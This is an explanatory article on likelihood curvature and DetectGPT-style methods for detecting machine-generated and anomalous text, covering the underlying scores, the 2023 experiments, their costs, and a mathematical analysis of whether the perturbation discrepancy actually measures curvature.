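# Likelihood curvature as a test for machine-generated and anomalous text

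## What is the likelihood of a text, and why is it not enough to spot unusual text?

Likelihood curvature measures how the probability that a language model assigns to a passage changes when the wording changes slightly. Researchers use it mainly to tell machine-written text from human writing. Related measures help them check whether a text was in a model's training data and find faulty examples in that data. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea to text detection. It reported that small rewrites of a machine-written passage tend to be less probable than the original, while those of a human passage can be more or less probable. Likelihood curvature builds on a simpler quantity, the likelihood of the text itself, which earlier detectors used alone.

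### Scoring a sentence token by token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detection with proprietary models, the probabilities after the word "President" are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald". To generate text, a program draws a token from such a list, appends it and repeats. To score an existing text, it runs the text through the model and records the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

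Take the sentence "The kettle began to boil", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| kettle | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| began | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| to | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| boil | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| Whole sentence | 0.0000016 | −13.35 |

The probability of the sentence is the product of the five probabilities. For a page of text that product becomes vanishingly small, so researchers add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood:

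log p(x) = Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

A higher log-likelihood, closer to zero, means a more probable text. Since longer texts add up more negative terms, most tests divide by the number of tokens, which gives −2.67 here. Perplexity is the exponential of this average with the minus sign removed, so it falls as the average log-likelihood rises. Here it is about 14.4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens at each step.

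Entropy concerns the whole list of candidates at a position. Suppose that after "The kettle began to" only four continuations are possible: "boil" (0.4), "whistle" (0.3), "steam" (0.2) and "sing" (0.1). The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so "boil" has a surprise of 0.92 and "sing" one of 2.30. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by the probabilities themselves:

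H = −Σ p log p = 1.28

"Boil" is therefore less surprising than the average token drawn at this point, and "sing" is more surprising. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) instead uses "entropy" for the average surprise of the tokens that actually occur, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

Researchers mostly evaluate tests built on such scores by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the test ranks more of these pairs incorrectly than correctly. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but classifying a single text does.

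### Thresholds on likelihood, rank and entropy

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a visual tool based on these quantities. The paper assumes that text generators mostly choose high-probability words, because this keeps the output fluent, and it proposes three tests of whether a text was produced this way. The first uses the probability of each word. The second uses the word's rank among all candidates, ordered from most to least probable. In the example above, "boil" has rank 1 and "sing" has rank 4. The third uses the entropy of the predicted distribution, since the paper expects a model's next-word predictions to be overconfident after machine-written context. The tool colours each word by rank, with green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest.

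The features were tested on 50 articles from each of six sources. Three were automated: two settings of the language model GPT-2, and Heliograf, the Washington Post's system for local sports and election reports. The human sources were children's books, New York Times articles and scientific abstracts. A classifier using average probability alone reached an AUROC of 0.71, with a spread of 0.25 across different splits of the sources. One using the four rank bands reached 0.87, with a spread of 0.07. The wide spread for average probability is an early sign that it is unreliable, because the result depended heavily on which sources were used. Human writers used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as the generators did.

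The colours also helped people. In a study with 35 students, accuracy rose from 54% without the overlay to 72% with it. Every student saw the plain texts first and had a short tutorial before the coloured ones, so practice may account for part of the gain.

Probability thresholds were less accurate than other simple detection methods. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report on OpenAI's release of GPT-2, used a threshold on total probability to identify GPT-2 output with 83% to 85% accuracy when each token was drawn from the 40 most likely. On text generated the same way, a basic classifier that counted words and word pairs was 93% to 97% accurate.

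Mitchell and colleagues later compared the older tests on five models, each scoring its own output. Average log-likelihood reached a mean AUROC of 0.83 on news, 0.82 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.95 on stories. Log-rank, which takes the logarithm of each rank before averaging so that one rare word does not dominate the average, was slightly better at 0.87, 0.87 and 0.96. Entropy was close to useless, and it was unclear whether high or low entropy indicated generated text. Gehrmann's reasoning implied that generated text would have low entropy, but Mitchell and colleagues more often found the opposite, so they treated high entropy as the sign of generated text. This gave an AUROC of 0.57 on news and 0.38 on stories, where treating low entropy as the sign would have worked better. A newer detection paper, *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), again describes low entropy as a sign of generated text.

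These tests are still used as baselines. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.80 for likelihood, 0.79 for log-rank and 0.68 for entropy across five benchmark settings, using Llama-3-8B to score the text. Token probabilities and entropy are also inputs to trained classifiers, including the system that *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026) set out to replicate. An AUROC of 0.80 is well above guessing, but it means that if one human text and one machine text are picked at random, the test ranks the human text as more machine-like about one time in five.

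### What a raw score mixes together

The raw likelihood of a text depends on how predictable its subject matter is, as well as on who or what wrote it. "The meeting will take place on Monday at ten" is likely under almost any model, even if a person wrote it. A machine-generated story about a lighthouse keeper who collects thunder may score far lower. Bao, Ren and colleagues point out that frequent tokens, common phrases and fluency all raise the probabilities, so a text with a high score may not be machine-generated.

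Czech texts that Al Ali and colleagues scored with a small Llama model show how large this effect is. GPT-4o wrote the generated versions. The numbers are average surprise per token, so lower means more predictable.

| Kind of text | Generated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| National corpus (mostly news and magazines) | 2.14 | 3.30 |
| Online news | 1.89 | 2.82 |
| Wikipedia | 1.67 | 2.40 |
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–2021 | – | 2.34 |
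| Essays by non-native speakers | – | 3.48 |

Within each of the first three rows, the machine text is clearly more predictable, so a threshold would work. A single threshold works less well across rows. A threshold of 2.72, halfway between the two corpus figures, separates the corpus texts almost perfectly, but it would also classify the average human Wikipedia article and the average thesis abstract as machine-generated, although the abstracts date from before ChatGPT. If the scores follow bell curves with the reported means and spreads, lowering the threshold to 2.2 would still flag about a third of the abstracts and would miss about two fifths of the generated corpus texts.

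Human and machine text are also harder to tell apart in predictable genres. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), a study of how the rules for picking tokens affect detection, found that WikiNews had the most predictable human writing of the collections tested and the lowest detectability. The paper attributes this to formulaic, factual prose being easier for a likelihood-based generator to approximate.

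This confusion can harm individual writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as machine-written, against 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had markedly lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-positive rate fell to 12%, so many of the essays passed as human only after a machine had edited them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57%.

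That study was small and its detectors date from 2023. Al Ali and colleagues ran the same English essays through a current commercial detector, which flagged 23% of the TOEFL set and none of the American set. Its output hardly correlated with perplexity. In Czech, they found the reverse pattern: non-native speakers wrote less predictable text than native pupils (3.48 against 3.19), apparently because spelling and grammar mistakes make tokens improbable. So a writer's background can shift the score in opposite directions in different languages.

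The opposite error occurs when a machine reworks human material. Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) used *DetectZoo*, a toolkit that reruns published detectors, to test average log-likelihood on news texts that models had produced in four ways. For ChatGPT, the AUROC was 0.94 when the model wrote the article itself, 0.63 when it expanded a text, 0.52 when it polished one and 0.34 when it rewrote one. The AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.74 on fresh articles to 0.46 on rewrites, and for the open model Qwen2-7B it fell from 0.76 to 0.35. In most of the rewriting cases, the human text was more probable than the machine's, so a detector that relied on likelihood would have done better by reversing its verdicts.

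Image researchers had found the same problem some years before. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gives higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its training photographs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that likelihood alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) traced much of the effect to simpler images getting higher likelihood, whatever they depict. It proposed correcting each score for the image's estimated complexity.

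### Comparing a text with its own variants

Curvature methods make a similar correction for text by comparing a passage's score with the scores of close variants that share its subject, length and most of its words. Whatever makes the subject easy or hard to predict affects the passage and its variants about equally, so subtracting one score from the other largely removes its effect.

With "boil", the kettle sentence has a log-likelihood of −13.35. The versions with "whistle", "steam" and "sing" average −14.13, so the original is higher by 0.79. If the sentence had ended in "sing", its log-likelihood would have been 1.06 below the average of its three variants. Suppose "samovar" replaces "kettle" and is a hundredth as probable, while the later probabilities stay the same. The log-likelihood of every version then falls by 4.6. That drop would make the sentence fail a test of raw likelihood,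 but the "boil" version is still 0.79 above the average of its variants.

In real passages, the probabilities of the unchanged words don't cancel as neatly, because changing one word alters the probabilities of the words after it. A variant that makes no sense will also have a low likelihood, whoever wrote the original. Mitchell and colleagues expected random token swaps to lower the log-probability every time, which would reveal nothing about authorship, so DetectGPT uses a second model to write plausible replacements. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) skips the rewriting and compares each token with the alternatives in the model's own list.

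### Which curvature, and which sign

In calculus, curvature is the second derivative, the rate at which a slope changes. If a passage is more probable than all its neighbours, it is at a peak of the log-likelihood, and the drop around it shows how sharp the peak is. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while the text changes.

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "curvature" differently, to mean how quickly a model's loss (its prediction error) rises when the weights vary and the data stay fixed. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the interpretability company Goodfire sorted directions in a model's weights by this kind of curvature. They found that removing the flattest directions suppressed the recitation of memorised passages. Both loss curvature and text curvature bear on what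 a model has memorised, but a result about one does not carry over to the other. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote.

The sign of the curvature can also be confusing, because papers describe the same pattern in opposite ways. Mitchell and colleagues write that machine text lies in regions of "negative curvature", the usual term in calculus, because the second derivative at a peak is negative. Bao, Zhao and colleagues use "positive curvature" when a text is more probable than its variants. It is simplest to ignore the sign of the derivative and refer to the score, which is high when the text is more probable than its variants.

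A text can be anomalous without having a high score. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains the puzzle of the house numbers by distinguishing the most probable outcomes from the typical ones. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it. Typical sequences contain about 600 heads, so a count far above or below that is suspicious.

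*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) proves a version of this for language models. As a generated text grows longer, its average surprise converges on the average entropy of the lists from which the model drew its tokens. Two human-written texts were anomalous for Llama 3.1 8B in opposite directions. An article from Harper's Magazine was several standard deviations more surprising than the entropy predicted, which the paper calls "under-typical". An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* was several standard deviations less surprising, or "over-typical". Its average entropy was only 0.11 bits, because the model had memorised the book and gave nearly every next word a probability close to 1. A text by OpenAI's o1 Pro was also under-typical for Llama, so a low likelihood under one model does not rule out that another model wrote the text.

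## How does DetectGPT test a passage?

DetectGPT makes about a hundred slightly reworded versions of a passage and measures how far their log-likelihood falls below the original's on average. A large fall counts as evidence that the source model wrote the passage. The method is "zero-shot", meaning it doesn't require training a classifier on examples of human and machine writing.

The idea came from a hunch about phrasing, which Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, explained in *Human Writer or AI?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). He said that even strong language models have subtle, arbitrary biases towards one phrasing of an idea over another. These biases shape the wording of a passage the model generates, so a small change will usually lower the probability the model gives it. People choose their words for other reasons, so Mitchell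 expected changes to a human phrase to raise the probability about as often as they lowered it.

### The perturbation discrepancy

Mitchell and colleagues turned this hunch into a quantity called the perturbation discrepancy:

d(x) = log p(x) − E[log p(x̃)]

Here x is the passage, p is the probability that the source model assigns, and x̃ is a small rewrite of x. E stands for the average over all the rewrites that the mask-filling model might produce. Nobody can list all of them, so the program estimates the average from a sample of k rewrites:

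d(x) ≈ log p(x) − (1/k) Σᵢ log p(x̃ᵢ)

The hypothesis is that, if the rewrites are themselves plausible text, d is large and positive for nearly every passage from the source model and close to zero for human writing. The paper also relates d to the second derivatives of the log-likelihood, but the test works without that interpretation.

### From passage to score

DetectGPT first hides pairs of neighbouring words at random until the gaps cover about 15% of the passage. A 200-word passage gets 15 gaps. Mitchell and colleagues took the 15% rate from BERT, an earlier model that Google trained to guess hidden words. They chose two-word gaps after trying lengths of two, five and ten on a separate set of news articles. The masking rate in their released code is 0.3 because it also counts one spare word on either side of each gap, which keeps the gaps apart, so only half of that 30% is hidden.

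T5, a Google model trained to restore missing stretches of text, then fills the gaps. Suppose the passage contains "She locked the shop and walked home along the canal", and the gap covers "walked home". T5 might supply "went back", "cycled home" or "hurried". T5 uses the words on both sides of the gap, so its choice usually fits the sentence. Each rewrite has its own random set of gaps, and T5 draws its words at random from its predicted probabilities, so a hundred runs give many different versions. If T5 skips a gap, the code discards the attempt and tries again.

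Next, the source model scores the original and every rewrite. The formula uses total log-likelihoods, but the released code uses the average per token. This matters because T5 can replace two words with one or with four, which changes the passage's length.

The program subtracts the average score of the rewrites from the score of the original, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewrites' scores. A fall of 0.1 is stronger evidence if the rewrites all score within 0.05 of one another than if their scores are spread over a range of 0.5. Mitchell and colleagues found that this division typically raised the AUROC by about 0.02. The algorithm printed in their paper divides by the square root of the standard deviation, which seems to be a slip, since the code divides by the standard deviation. The detector in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text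 Detection Under Generative Distribution* (2025), which still uses the DetectGPT score as one of its components, also divides by the standard deviation.

Finally, the program compares the score with a threshold and flags the passage if the score is higher. The threshold should be above zero because human passages usually lose a little likelihood too, as T5's substitutes are on average slightly less apt than the words they replace. For text from one 2.7-billion-parameter model, Mitchell and colleagues found that a single threshold slightly below 0.1, applied to the discrepancy before division, separated human from machine passages across four kinds of writing.

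DetectGPT can rank passages without any labelled examples, but its scores are not probabilities. A score of 3 doesn't mean that a passage is three times as likely to be machine-written as one with a score of 1. A user who wants calibrated probabilities needs some labelled examples. The 2025 ensemble converts scores to probabilities by fitting a logistic curve to passages of known authorship.

### Two passages worked through

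The example below compares a machine-generated story about a lighthouse keeper with a human-written notice about a meeting. Its log-likelihoods per token are invented, and it uses five rewrites instead of a hundred.

| | Generated story | Human notice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.60 | −2.10 |
| Rewrite 1 | −2.75 | −2.05 |
| Rewrite 2 | −2.82 | −2.19 |
| Rewrite 3 | −2.68 | −2.08 |
| Rewrite 4 | −2.78 | −2.17 |
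| Rewrite 5 | −2.72 | −2.11 |
| Average of the rewrites | −2.75 | −2.12 |
| Perturbation discrepancy | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation of the rewrites | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| Final score | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Raw likelihood would rank these two passages in the wrong order, but the discrepancy ranks them correctly. Every rewrite of the story is less probable than the original, while two of the five rewrites of the notice are more probable than the original.

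The example also shows why one rewrite is too few. If the program had drawn only the third rewrite of the story and the second of the notice, it would have measured a fall of 0.08 for the story and 0.09 for the notice, and ranked the human-written notice as more machine-like.

### The 2023 experiments

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of English writing: BBC news articles from the XSum dataset, Wikipedia paragraphs from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, and stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts. They gave a model the first 30 tokens of each human text and let it continue, drawing each token directly from its predicted probabilities. Then they cut the human text and the machine text to the same number of words. They describe samples of 500 texts, but their released scripts use 500 for news and stories and 312 for Wikipedia.

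This design controls for some of what distorts a raw likelihood score, because the two texts in a pair have the same opening, roughly the same subject and the same length. The code leaves the 30-token human opening in each machine sample. Samples were at most 200 tokens long including the opening, so a person wrote at least 15% of each "machine" passage. If anything, that makes detection harder.

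Five models generated the texts: GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters, OPT and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion each, GPT-J with 6 billion and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. Each model scored its own output against the human originals, using 100 rewrites per passage. The mask-filling model was T5, with 11 billion parameters for GPT-NeoX and 3 billion for the others. The table gives AUROCs. Log-rank was the best earlier test on all three datasets.

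| Human source | Best earlier test, mean of five models | DetectGPT, mean of five models | DetectGPT on GPT-2 XL | DetectGPT on GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (XSum) | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Wikipedia (SQuAD) | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The improvement is large for news, moderate for Wikipedia and slight for stories, where log-rank left little room for improvement. DetectGPT's performance also declines with model size, which the averages don't show. On Wikipedia paragraphs, it was nearly perfect for the smallest model and well short of that for the largest, although the older tests declined too. On news by GPT-NeoX, the comparison highlighted in the paper's abstract, DetectGPT scored 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier test.

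The main experiments sampled from the full list of tokens. Further runs sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens, or from the smallest set with a combined probability of 96%. Both restrictions made detection easier on average.

Press coverage made these results sound stronger than they were. Stanford HAI told readers that the tool "accurately identifies authorship 95% of the time", which appears to present the AUROC of 0.95 for GPT-NeoX news as if it were accuracy. If the scores of human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC corresponds to about 88% accuracy at the best threshold. At a stricter threshold that wrongly flags only one human text in a hundred, the test would catch about half of the machine texts. A teacher would care more about that figure than about the AUROC. According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, Mitchell said of AI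 detectors in general, in a talk he gave there in October 2024 while working at OpenAI, that "false positives are a big problem".

### Comparison with trained classifiers

Mitchell and colleagues compared DetectGPT, a zero-shot test, with two classifiers that OpenAI had trained on labelled examples to recognise GPT-2's output. Both classifiers were released in 2019 and were versions of RoBERTa, a text-reading model. The researchers used 200 samples each of two familiar kinds of text, both English news, and two unfamiliar kinds, German news and answers to biomedical research questions.

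On the two English news datasets, the trained classifiers matched or outperformed DetectGPT. They did much worse on biomedical text and failed altogether on German news. DetectGPT worked on all four datasets, although the researchers had to replace T5 with a multilingual version for German. The German result is easier to interpret than the biomedical one because the same multilingual model, mGPT, generated the German news and one of the English datasets, so only the language changed. The biomedical texts came from a model trained on medical papers, so both the subject and the generator were new to the classifiers. A classifier trained on German or medical examples might well have done better, but this would have required collecting those examples.

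The researchers then tested DetectGPT on text from GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model they could reach only through OpenAI's paid interface. The released script uses 150 texts per dataset and up to 75 rewrites. For the biomedical set, GPT-3 received the question and wrote the answer.

| Method | Biomedical answers | News | Stories | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
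| Larger RoBERTa classifier | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Average log-likelihood | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

DetectGPT and the larger classifier did equally well on average, but the classifier did better on news and stories and far worse on biomedical answers. On stories, DetectGPT did no better than raw likelihood. DetectGPT's main advantage at this scale was that its accuracy hardly varied with the subject.

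These are historical results. The GPT-3 version in the script and the five open models are plain text-continuation models, without the later training that turns such a model into a chat assistant.

### Simulated editing

People often edit generated text before they use it. To imitate this, Mitchell and colleagues took machine-written news passages, hid random five-word stretches and had T5 replace them, then ran the detectors on the result. All the leading methods became less accurate as T5 replaced a larger share of the text. DetectGPT remained the most accurate, with an AUROC above 0.8 when nearly a quarter of the text had been replaced. According to Stanford HAI's more cautious summary, detection still worked fairly well when the edits touched fewer than 10% to 15% of the words.

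T5 is an imperfect substitute for a human editor. It replaces random stretches of text with fluent, expected words, whereas a person might reorder an argument, cut a weak sentence or add a personal detail, and a student might revise specifically to escape detection. The experiment shows that the signal weakens gradually as more of the wording is replaced, but it gives much less information about deliberate rewriting.

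### What the quality of the rewrites contributes

Several further experiments varied the rewriting step, and they explain a good deal about why the method works.

Each rewrite gives a noisy reading, so the number of rewrites matters. In the worked example, single rewrites scatter around their average by about 0.05. Averaging 100 of them cuts the expected error in that average to about 0.005, much smaller than the gap of 0.13 between the two discrepancies. Mitchell and colleagues tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 rewrites on sets of 100 texts. Accuracy rose up to about 100 rewrites and then levelled off. The remaining errors presumably occur because the true discrepancies of some human and machine passages overlap, which more averaging can't fix.

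DetectGPT performs well with fewer rewrites. *Looking Under the Hood of DetectGPT*, a 2023 Stanford student project by Du, Lian and Yang with Mitchell as a mentor, used GPT-J to score news articles that GPT-J had written. The AUROC was 0.88 with 5 rewrites, 0.91 with 10 and 0.95 with 20.

The mask-filling model matters at least as much. Mitchell and colleagues combined four sizes of GPT-2 with T5 models ranging from T5-small (60 million parameters) to the 3-billion-parameter version. For every size of GPT-2, a larger T5 gave better detection. They also tried replacing words with random tokens from the vocabulary. This worked poorly, as expected, since the test requires plausible rewrites.

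*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) examined the effect of using a weak mask-filling model. T5-small produced clumsy rewrites, which lowered the likelihood of both human and machine passages. The highest discrepancies rose from about 0.2 with the 3-billion-parameter T5 to about 0.6 with T5-small, but the two groups became harder to tell apart. A large discrepancy can therefore result from bad rewriting rather than machine authorship, and a threshold chosen with one mask-filling model can't be carried over to another. With T5-small, the cut-off of 0.1 would flag many human texts.

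Some words may also be more informative to replace than others. In "depends on the weather", grammar nearly requires "on", so a human and a model would both write it, and T5 would probably put it back. Nouns, verbs and adjectives leave a writer more choice, so Du and colleagues made the program favour replacing them. They tested this on 150 pairs of texts, with GPT-J as the writer and a smaller model, GPT-2 medium, as the scorer. On news, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.90 with two rewrites and from 0.86 to 0.92 with five. On stories, the gains were 0.04 and 0.01. With 150 pairs, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be chance, so the improvement is reasonably clear for news and doubtful for stories. The students deliberately used few rewrites, and they didn't test whether the choice of words still matters with a hundred.

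Mitchell and colleagues sorted their pairs into short, medium and long thirds and found that the effect of length varied with the dataset and the model, even though longer passages contain more evidence. They suggested that the method could even do worse on very long passages, because T5 fills all the gaps at once and may make mistakes when there are many. A 1,000-word essay would have about 75 gaps. They proposed rewriting in several rounds with fewer gaps each, and the released code has a setting for this. Their generated passages were at most about a page long, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method handles a full essay.

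### Cost and access

Mitchell and colleagues name the computation DetectGPT requires as a limitation. A raw likelihood test runs the scoring model once per passage, while DetectGPT with 100 rewrites runs it 101 times and also needs T5 to generate 100 sets of replacements. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025), which presents a later detector, also identifies producing and scoring the rewrites as computational burdens.

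Testing a passage with a commercial model also costs money. A 200-token passage and its 75 rewrites contain about 15,000 tokens, and according to a comment in the released code, OpenAI counted each token twice when it returned the probabilities. Testing less than a page of text therefore used about 30,000 billable tokens. Because of the price, Du and colleagues cut their GPT-3 runs to 20 passages with 20 rewrites each. Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid the rewriting. *FIBER* (2026), for example, takes its main signal from Fast-DetectGPT instead.

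The second limitation is that the test needs access to the source model's probability for every token in a text that the user supplies. Open models provide these probabilities, and so did OpenAI's interface to GPT-3. ChatGPT's interface did not when Du and colleagues tested it, so they had to score its output with other models.

The method also needs a mask-filling model that can write sensible alternatives for the kind of text being tested. T5 covers ordinary English and its multilingual version covers many other languages, but Mitchell and colleagues expect accuracy to fall in fields where no available model can produce meaningful rewordings.

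## Does the drop in likelihood measure curvature?

The drop in likelihood measures curvature under certain conditions, but DetectGPT's rewrites probably don't meet them. Mitchell and colleagues show that the drop, which they call the perturbation discrepancy, approximates the curvature of the log-likelihood if the edits are small random steps with no preferred direction. A mask-filling model takes large steps and tends to replace rare wording with common wording. A large drop is still evidence about authorship, but it can result from how the mask-filling model rewrites text as well as from the shape of the log-likelihood.

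### The derivation

Let f(x) be the log-likelihood of a passage, and suppose for now that x is a point in a continuous space with many coordinates. At each point, f has a second derivative along every axis and a mixed second derivative for every pair of axes. These derivatives form a square matrix, the Hessian H. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total curvature along all the axes. At a sharp peak, the trace is large and negative.

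Hutchinson's estimator, published in 1990, finds the trace by probing the matrix with random vectors:

tr(H) = E[zᵀHz]

The entries of z are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. zᵀHz is the sum of Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over all pairs i and j. The product zᵢzⱼ averages 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are the same, so the average of zᵀHz is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is its trace. For example, suppose H has −2 and −4 on the diagonal and 1 in the other two places, and each entry of z is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Then zᵀHz is −4 when the two entries of z agree and −8 when they differ, so its average is −6, which equals the trace.

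The quantity zᵀHz is also the second derivative of f in the direction z. A program can estimate it by stepping a distance h both ways and comparing the results with the starting point:

zᵀHz ≈ [f(x + hz) + f(x − hz) − 2f(x)] / h²

Mitchell and colleagues set h to 1 and average over z:

−tr(H) ≈ 2f(x) − E[f(x + z) + f(x − z)]

If z and −z are equally likely, the two terms in the bracket have the same average, so

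−tr(H)/2 ≈ f(x) − E[f(x + z)]

The right-hand side is the perturbation discrepancy, with x + z in place of the rewritten passage.

### Which assumptions mask-filling meets

The derivation needs a smooth function on a continuous space, but a passage is a string of tokens, and no word lies halfway between "walked" and "cycled". Mitchell and colleagues therefore place passages in a "latent semantic space", where a small step is a small change of meaning. In their picture, T5 first picks a nearby meaning and then puts it into words. The paper doesn't construct this space. The idea also fits poorly with the paper's explanation of why the test works, which is that a model assigns higher likelihood to some phrasings of an idea than to others, roughly arbitrarily. If so, likelihood depends on wording as well as meaning. The space would have to represent both, and it is unclear what a small step between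 wordings would be.

The steps should also be small, or f should be close to quadratic over the length of a step, because the finite-difference formula is exact for quadratic functions. A rewrite changes up to 30 words of a 200-word passage at once, and a single rare word can change the log-likelihood by several units. A numerical analyst would check the step size by halving h and confirming that the estimate barely changes, and the nearest equivalent for text is to mask fewer words.

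The assumption that the entries are independent with unit variance matters less. If the edits have covariance matrix Σ, the estimator gives tr(HΣ), which is still a kind of curvature but gives more weight to the directions in which the edits vary most.

Symmetry is much harder to satisfy, because it requires every edit to be as likely as its reverse. T5's edits tend towards more expected words, so it would often replace "samovar" with "kettle" but hardly ever do the reverse. Numerical data allow symmetric noise, but researchers don't always use it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Detecting Large Model-Generated Time Series* (2025) adapts DetectGPT by replacing selected values with others from nearby moments in the series, which would tend to flatten spikes and seldom create them.

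### What a preferred direction does

A Taylor expansion shows how much the drift matters. Mitchell and colleagues don't consider this case. Let g be the gradient of f, meaning its slope along each axis, let μ be the average edit, and let S be the average of zzᵀ. Near x,

f(x + z) ≈ f(x) + gᵀz + ½zᵀHz

Averaging over the edits gives

d(x) ≈ −gᵀμ − ½tr(HS)

With symmetric noise of unit variance, μ is zero, S is the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the original result. Drift adds a term that depends on the slope, not on the curvature. If the edits tend to lower the likelihood, the discrepancy is positive even where the curvature is zero. Making the edits smaller increases the relative size of the slope term, because halving them halves the slope term but cuts the curvature term to a quarter.

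The simplest example is a one-dimensional bell curve. Up to a constant, log p = −x²/2, so the slope at x is −x and the second derivative is −1 everywhere. Adding symmetric noise of variance 1 raises the average of x² by 1, so the discrepancy is 0.5 at every point.

Now let the edits pull towards the centre, by halving x and then adding noise of variance 0.75. The average of the squared new position is 0.25x² + 0.75, which gives

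d(x) = x²/8 + 0.375 − x²/2 = 0.375(1 − x²)

| Position x | Log-likelihood relative to the peak | Second derivative | Discrepancy, symmetric edits | Discrepancy, edits pulled to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1 | 0.50 | −1.13 |
| 3 | −4.5 | −1 | 0.50 | −3.00 |

The last column is positive for ordinary points and negative for unusual ones, although the curvature is the same at every point. The values in that column are the log-likelihood multiplied by 0.75, plus a constant.

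This suggests another explanation of why DetectGPT outperforms raw likelihood. Suppose a passage has two coordinates, one for its subject and one for its wording, and the rewriter changes only the wording. The pulled discrepancy then depends on how unusual the wording is, not on the subject. It therefore acts as a likelihood test with the effect of subject removed, a correction that raw likelihood lacks.

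The same toy model can reproduce the pattern that Mitchell and colleagues reported. Suppose the wording coordinate has variance 1 in machine passages and 2 in human ones, because people's word choices are less predictable to the model, and suppose the rewriter's noise variance doubles to 1.5. The discrepancy becomes 0.75 − 0.375x², which averages 0.375 for machine passages and 0 for human ones. Symmetric edits would give 0.5 for both groups, so in this example an exact measurement of curvature couldn't distinguish them, although the biased edits do. Real text is far more complicated, but the example shows that a difference in discrepancy doesn't establish a difference in curvature.

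DetectGPT's final score depends on slope again, because it divides the discrepancy by the standard deviation of the rewrites' scores, which vary more where the slope is steeper. On the bell curve, with symmetric, bell-shaped noise, that standard deviation is √(x² + 0.5). The final score therefore falls from 0.71 at the centre to 0.16 at x = 3, even though the curvature is constant.

### An earlier second-order analysis, of images

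The expansion had already appeared in work on image models. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* used it to explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers. The paper expanded the log-likelihood around a single point x₀ and compared its average over the two collections. The difference has the same two parts as before:

gᵀ(difference in means) + ½tr(H × difference in covariances)

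To remove the slope term, the researchers assumed that the two collections have equal means and took that common mean as x₀. When they checked this against the data, the house-number means all fell within the range of the CIFAR-10 means, and the largest gap at any coordinate was under 38 pixel levels. The variances in the paper imply a standard deviation of roughly 63 levels for a CIFAR-10 pixel, so a gap of that size isn't negligible, but it applies only to the worst coordinate.

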